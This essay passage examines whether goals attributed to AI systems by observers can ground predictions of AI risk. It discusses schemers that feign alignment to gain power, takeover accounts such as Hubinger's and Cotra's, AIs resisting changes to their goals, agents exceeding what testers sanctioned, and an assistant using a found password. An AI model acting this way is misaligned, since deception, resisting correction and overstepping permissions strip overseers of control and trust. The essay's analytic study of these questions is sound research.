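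Attributed beliefs and desires also have causal effects. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the crowd's size better than its colour or lettering does. Dennett concluded that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause.

That seems to show that Fodor's requirement is too strong for ordinary prediction. The two kinds of system behave differently when conditions change. A bird taken to much thinner air keeps the same size wings, while an engineer who has the equations can design bigger ones. The risk argument is largely about what machines will do when conditions change.

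### The best model of a laptop

The AI researchers Ronny Fernandez and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether goals attributed by an observer can support a warning about AI. Shah had argued, much as Hanson did in 2008, that every behaviour maximizes some utility function, even the behaviour of a robot that just twitches. Grace (2021) concluded from this that a notion of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour can't imply danger, since not every behaviour endangers humanity.

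Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted this and proposed a narrower notion. A system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as maximizing some utility function. The twitching robot fails this test, as the coin that always lands heads failed Yudkowsky's, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than a utility-maximizing model and predicts the robot just as accurately.

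Fernandez then tried to derive a warning from this definition, arguing that most systems more intelligent than we are will probably be easiest to predict by treating them as maximizers. The easiest way to predict a maximizer is often to imagine having its goal. Someone with a demanding goal would want more computing power and would not want to be switched off, so we should expect the same of the system.

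Shah answered that this "proves too much". Many of his relatives treat their laptops as though they were pursuing goals, because without technical knowledge they have no better model. He saw this as no reason for them to worry that their laptops will take over the world. He thought "the best model is a goal" could mean that the goal predicts the system's behaviour in new situations very accurately, or that we know so little that a goal is our best guess. In his view, the second meaning describes our knowledge rather than the system, so it gives no reason to expect the system to gather power.

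Fernandez replied that the definition also counts a mouse as goal-directed, and would be a bad definition if it implied that mice are dangerous. A system's danger grows with the optimization power it has in your best model of it. In that model, a mouse can find cheese and do little else.

Fernandez's rule deals with the mouse, and with a laptop whose owner thinks it is stubborn. It doesn't deal with an owner who thinks the laptop is a genius waiting to act, because a bad model can credit a system with any amount of power. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett pointed out that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. The laptop's owner would likewise lose money betting against a technician who knows that the memory is full. So the rule should also require the model to have a record of successful predictions in circumstances like those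 the warning is about.

A commenter on the exchange objected that to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, someone would have to work out what it would do and compare that with what various maximizers would do. Anyone who could do that could check directly whether the AI would deceive us. The objection is fair when the AI exists only as a design. Once people have built the system, they can observe it in some situations and use an attributed ordering to predict what it will do in others. Those predictions are more reliable for some parts of the risk argument than for others.

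### Getting round obstacles

Attributed orderings are most useful for predicting that a system will overcome obstacles. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a rat that has learned to take three steps and press a lever when it hears a note. Someone then moves the rat back until the lever is six steps away. If the rat only repeats its movements, it will take three steps and paw the air. If it walks six steps and presses the lever, an observer who said "it's going for the lever" will have predicted its behavior correctly without looking inside its brain.

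The prediction holds only if the system keeps pursuing the same end in the circumstances concerned and can change its methods. A cactus meets the first condition but not the second, since it grows spines even in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. An ant infected with a certain parasite fails the first, because no single goal accounts for all its behavior. It forages for its own benefit, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and so pass the parasite on.

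*Two Tales of AI Takeover* predicts that developers will train AIs that meet both conditions, at least once the user has entered a prompt. Such an agent will then try to complete the task even if a tool is missing or some code won't run. A long record of agents doing this is good evidence that they will do it again, whether the observer or the agent supplies the ordering. Yudkowsky's reply is also strongest here, because if someone sets a harmful task, the agent's persistence is dangerous under any theory of what the agent wants.

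As with Soares's near-tautology, though, the record supports predictions only about obstacles like those the agents have already met. Most of these have been technical faults, while the risk argument is mainly about people who say no. In the July 2026 incidents, agents went beyond what their testers had sanctioned, but this doesn't show how agents treat refusals in general. A fair trial would block some agents with a technical fault and others by withdrawing permission, with both obstacles equally easy to get around. If agents get past both equally often, the prediction extends to human refusals. If they stop when someone refuses, an observer should instead attribute to them an ordering that ranks stopping above finishing without permission.

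### Outcomes that were never on offer

Predictions about new outcomes are much weaker. Suppose an observer has watched an office assistant choose among three outcomes:

- A: it finishes a report from the files it was given.
- B: it asks a colleague for help.
- C: it gives up.

The assistant always prefers A to B and B to C. Then a fourth outcome, D, becomes possible, in which the assistant finishes a better report by using a password it has found. D could rank above A, between A and B, between B and C, or below C. All four orderings fit everything the observer has seen. If D ranks above A, a capable assistant will pursue it as soon as it can.

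More untested outcomes make the problem worse. With two, there are 20 ways to complete the ordering, and A stays on top in 12 of them. With n untested outcomes, A stays on top in 3/(3 + n) of the possible orderings, which is only 3 per cent when n is 97. These fractions are probabilities only if every ordering is equally likely.

Observers can usually find a short description of the ordering that also covers outcomes not on the list. If A, B and C are prizes of £30, £20 and £10, "it prefers more money" fits the record, so anyone would expect a new prize of £40 to rank first. If the £40 is stolen, "it prefers more money" still ranks it first, but "it prefers more honestly obtained money" may not, and the record fits both descriptions because none of the earlier prizes was stolen.

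Dennett accepted that people who are good at attributing beliefs and desires can still disagree about a case that matters enormously. He imagined Brown and Jones, who interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the years, and both write off their mistakes as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires. Even if she kills herself, Jones might dismiss his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

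Dennett's tolerance makes sense for someone placing many small bets, but one prediction matters more to Ella's friends than all the dinners. A company deciding whether to give an AI control of its security is in the same position as the friends. Thousands of successful predictions about the AI's ordinary work may not help the company choose between two interpretations that differ only about what the AI will do with that control. Dennett also allowed that someone who looked closely enough at the physical details might have been able to predict what Ella would do. Information about a system's workings could therefore be most useful in the rare cases where good attributions disagree.

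How much an observer can infer from a record of behaviour is partly a mathematical question. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) answered it for an idealized AI in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assumed that the observer knows the AI's goal, that the AI chooses whatever would best achieve that goal according to its model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the AI's decisions in training. They made no claim about what is physically inside the AI, so their results apply even if the model is only something the observer attributes to it.

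In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, say a tablet and an injection. Two in every five patients have good blood pressure. Of those two, the injection makes both healthy and the tablet only one. A new drug then gives everybody good blood pressure. Will the AI now choose the injection?

Nobody can tell. Among the two patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the injection does better by one patient. The other three never had good blood pressure in training, so the AI might believe anything about how they would respond. If it believes that the tablet would make all three healthy and the injection none, the tablet does better overall by two patients in five. If it believes the reverse, the injection does better by four in five. Both beliefs are consistent with everything the AI has seen and done.

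The prediction would be safe if the new condition had been common enough in training. For example, if four patients in five had good blood pressure, with the same success rates, the injection would lead by two patients, and the one remaining patient couldn't reverse that lead.

Bellot and colleagues also proved that if an AI knows conditions have changed but nobody can say how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The same is true if the AI has learned a goal of its own that may be unrelated to the one the observer measures. If the AI's own standard counts a patient as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured standard does, past behaviour again sets some limits, but in the example they are too wide to show which treatment the AI will choose.

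With language models, the observer often has to guess both beliefs and goals together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose motives are fairly predictable: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Someone who sees a dog go straight to a cupboard can assume that it wants food and infer that it thinks there is food inside. If a model tells a user something false, it may be mistaken, or it may be trying to please or mislead the user, and the observer has no similar list of motives to help decide which.

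Several kinds of evidence would strengthen predictions about D. The most direct test is to offer D in a safe imitation of the real situation and see what the system does. Testers can't think of every D, but they can separate features that used to go together, for example by offering a larger prize gained by theft and a smaller one gained honestly. Bellot and colleagues proved that watching an AI that understands several environments narrows the range of things it might do in a new one. Examining a system's internal representations can also help testers identify its beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* evaluates an agent's moves against both the true layout of its surroundings and the agent's internal representation of them. This helps with cases like Levine's delivery drone, where a wrong map can look like a different goal.

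### Counting possible goals

The fourth of the five steps is that *most* preferences a future AI might have conflict with ours. "Most" requires a probability distribution over what AIs will steer towards, which a list of conceivable preferences doesn't provide.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against a similar inference about schemers, AIs that pretend to share our interests while planning to gain power. According to this inference, schemers could have almost any goal, while an AI that isn't a schemer must have benign motives. There would therefore be more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training would probably produce a schemer.

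Counting in this way is a problem because the answer depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities. For example, an observer who divides a coffee machine's possible goals into "make coffee" and "anything else" might give each a probability of a half. If the observer instead splits "anything else" into 99 different goals and treats all 100 as equally likely, the probability of "make coffee" falls to 1 per cent, even though the machine hasn't changed.

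Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the essay, says the most plausible way to rescue the count combines two ideas. One is "goal realism", roughly the view that a goal is a real part of a system, distinct from the behaviour it explains. The other, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, is to assign equal probabilities only to the most basic possibilities, those that explain the rest. The essay attacks goal realism to block this defence. The defence fails anyway if observers attribute every ordering, because an attributed ordering summarizes behaviour that has some other cause. Equal probabilities would then have to apply to that cause.

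Defenders of the fourth step can sample the systems that training produces instead of counting descriptions, because training is a physical process that produces some systems more often than others. Researchers could train 200 models the way developers do, varying only the random starting points, and put each model in situations that its training didn't cover. If 150 of them did something disastrous, that would restore the fourth step even though an observer had attributed every ordering. If only two did, "most" would be false, but a disaster could still follow if a company released one of them. Training a leading model 200 times would cost far too much, so researchers would have to use small models and argue that the results carry over to larger ones.

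Evidence of this kind is thin. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that trained goals sometimes carry over wrongly to new situations and that developers will miss some of these errors. But it argues that no known example comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would require, and that many examples involve very simple systems. One is an agent that collects keys and ignores treasure chests. The paper notes that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake.

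The point about simple systems is fair, but the one about explaining mistakes is less reassuring, given how often Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it would call an attack harmful.

According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, more theorists have turned to formal theorems about power-seeking because informal arguments have failed to persuade. But even a proof that power would help with most goals would leave the fourth step incomplete, because it wouldn't show how often training produces systems that are guided by such goals.

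### Defending a goal against change

The most worrying prediction is that an AI will stop its developers from changing its goal. Häggström's explanation of why a machine would do this works only if the machine itself has the preference ordering, because a machine does not use an ordering that exists only in an observer's description of it.

A system can persistently pursue a target without resisting changes to it. During a fever, for example, the brain raises the body's target temperature, and the patient shivers until the body reaches it. Before the fever, an observer who described the body as aiming for 37°C could have correctly predicted that it would resist cold weather, but would have been wrong to infer that it would also resist a change to its target.

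Shah's twitching robot illustrates the same gap. It just twitches, but a second robot might plan how to cause as much twitching as possible. An observer could describe both with the same ordering as long as both are twitching. If an engineer comes to reprogram them, only the second has a reason to interfere. Shah agreed that the second robot would be dangerous.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* finds that two well-known accounts of how AI might seize power both depend on a machine like the second robot. In Evan Hubinger's account, an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other long-term goal later. In Ajeya Cotra's, an AI called Alex learns to maximize the reward it gets in training, then takes over after release to control that reward. Both accounts assume that training will by default produce an AI that cares about outcomes beyond its current task in every context and plans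 by an internal ranking of those outcomes, since otherwise neither AI would have a reason to plot. The essay questions the arguments for this assumption.

An agent can hold an ordering without having anything like a written list. Dennett's example of the wing suggests that training could give an AI a habit of resisting certain changes without any explicit statement of what it is protecting. Behaviour could therefore provide much of the evidence that an agent holds an ordering. Researchers could tell one copy of an agent that tomorrow's update will change its goal, and tell another copy that the update will change how it formats dates. If the first copy interferes with the update and the second accepts it, and this happens in many different settings, an observer can reasonably predict that the agent will defend its goal again.

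The agent can resist selectively only if something inside it responds differently to the two announcements. Researchers could look for internal activity that differs between them, suppress it, and see whether the resistance disappears. If it did, they would have found something that tracks a threat to the goal and causes the agent to defend it. The low ratings that Mazeika and colleagues' larger models gave to futures with reversed preferences do not come close to showing such a mechanism.

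An agent that passes every such test might be pretending. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that agents with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive us about them, which would make the goals harder to detect. A model could also learn to behave well whenever it sees signs of a test, without having a goal to hide. But to hide a goal deliberately, a system must in some way keep track of the goal and of what would happen if people discovered it. Anyone who attributes a passed test to deliberate deception is therefore assuming that the AI holds a preference ordering, and needs some evidence for that besides the passed test.
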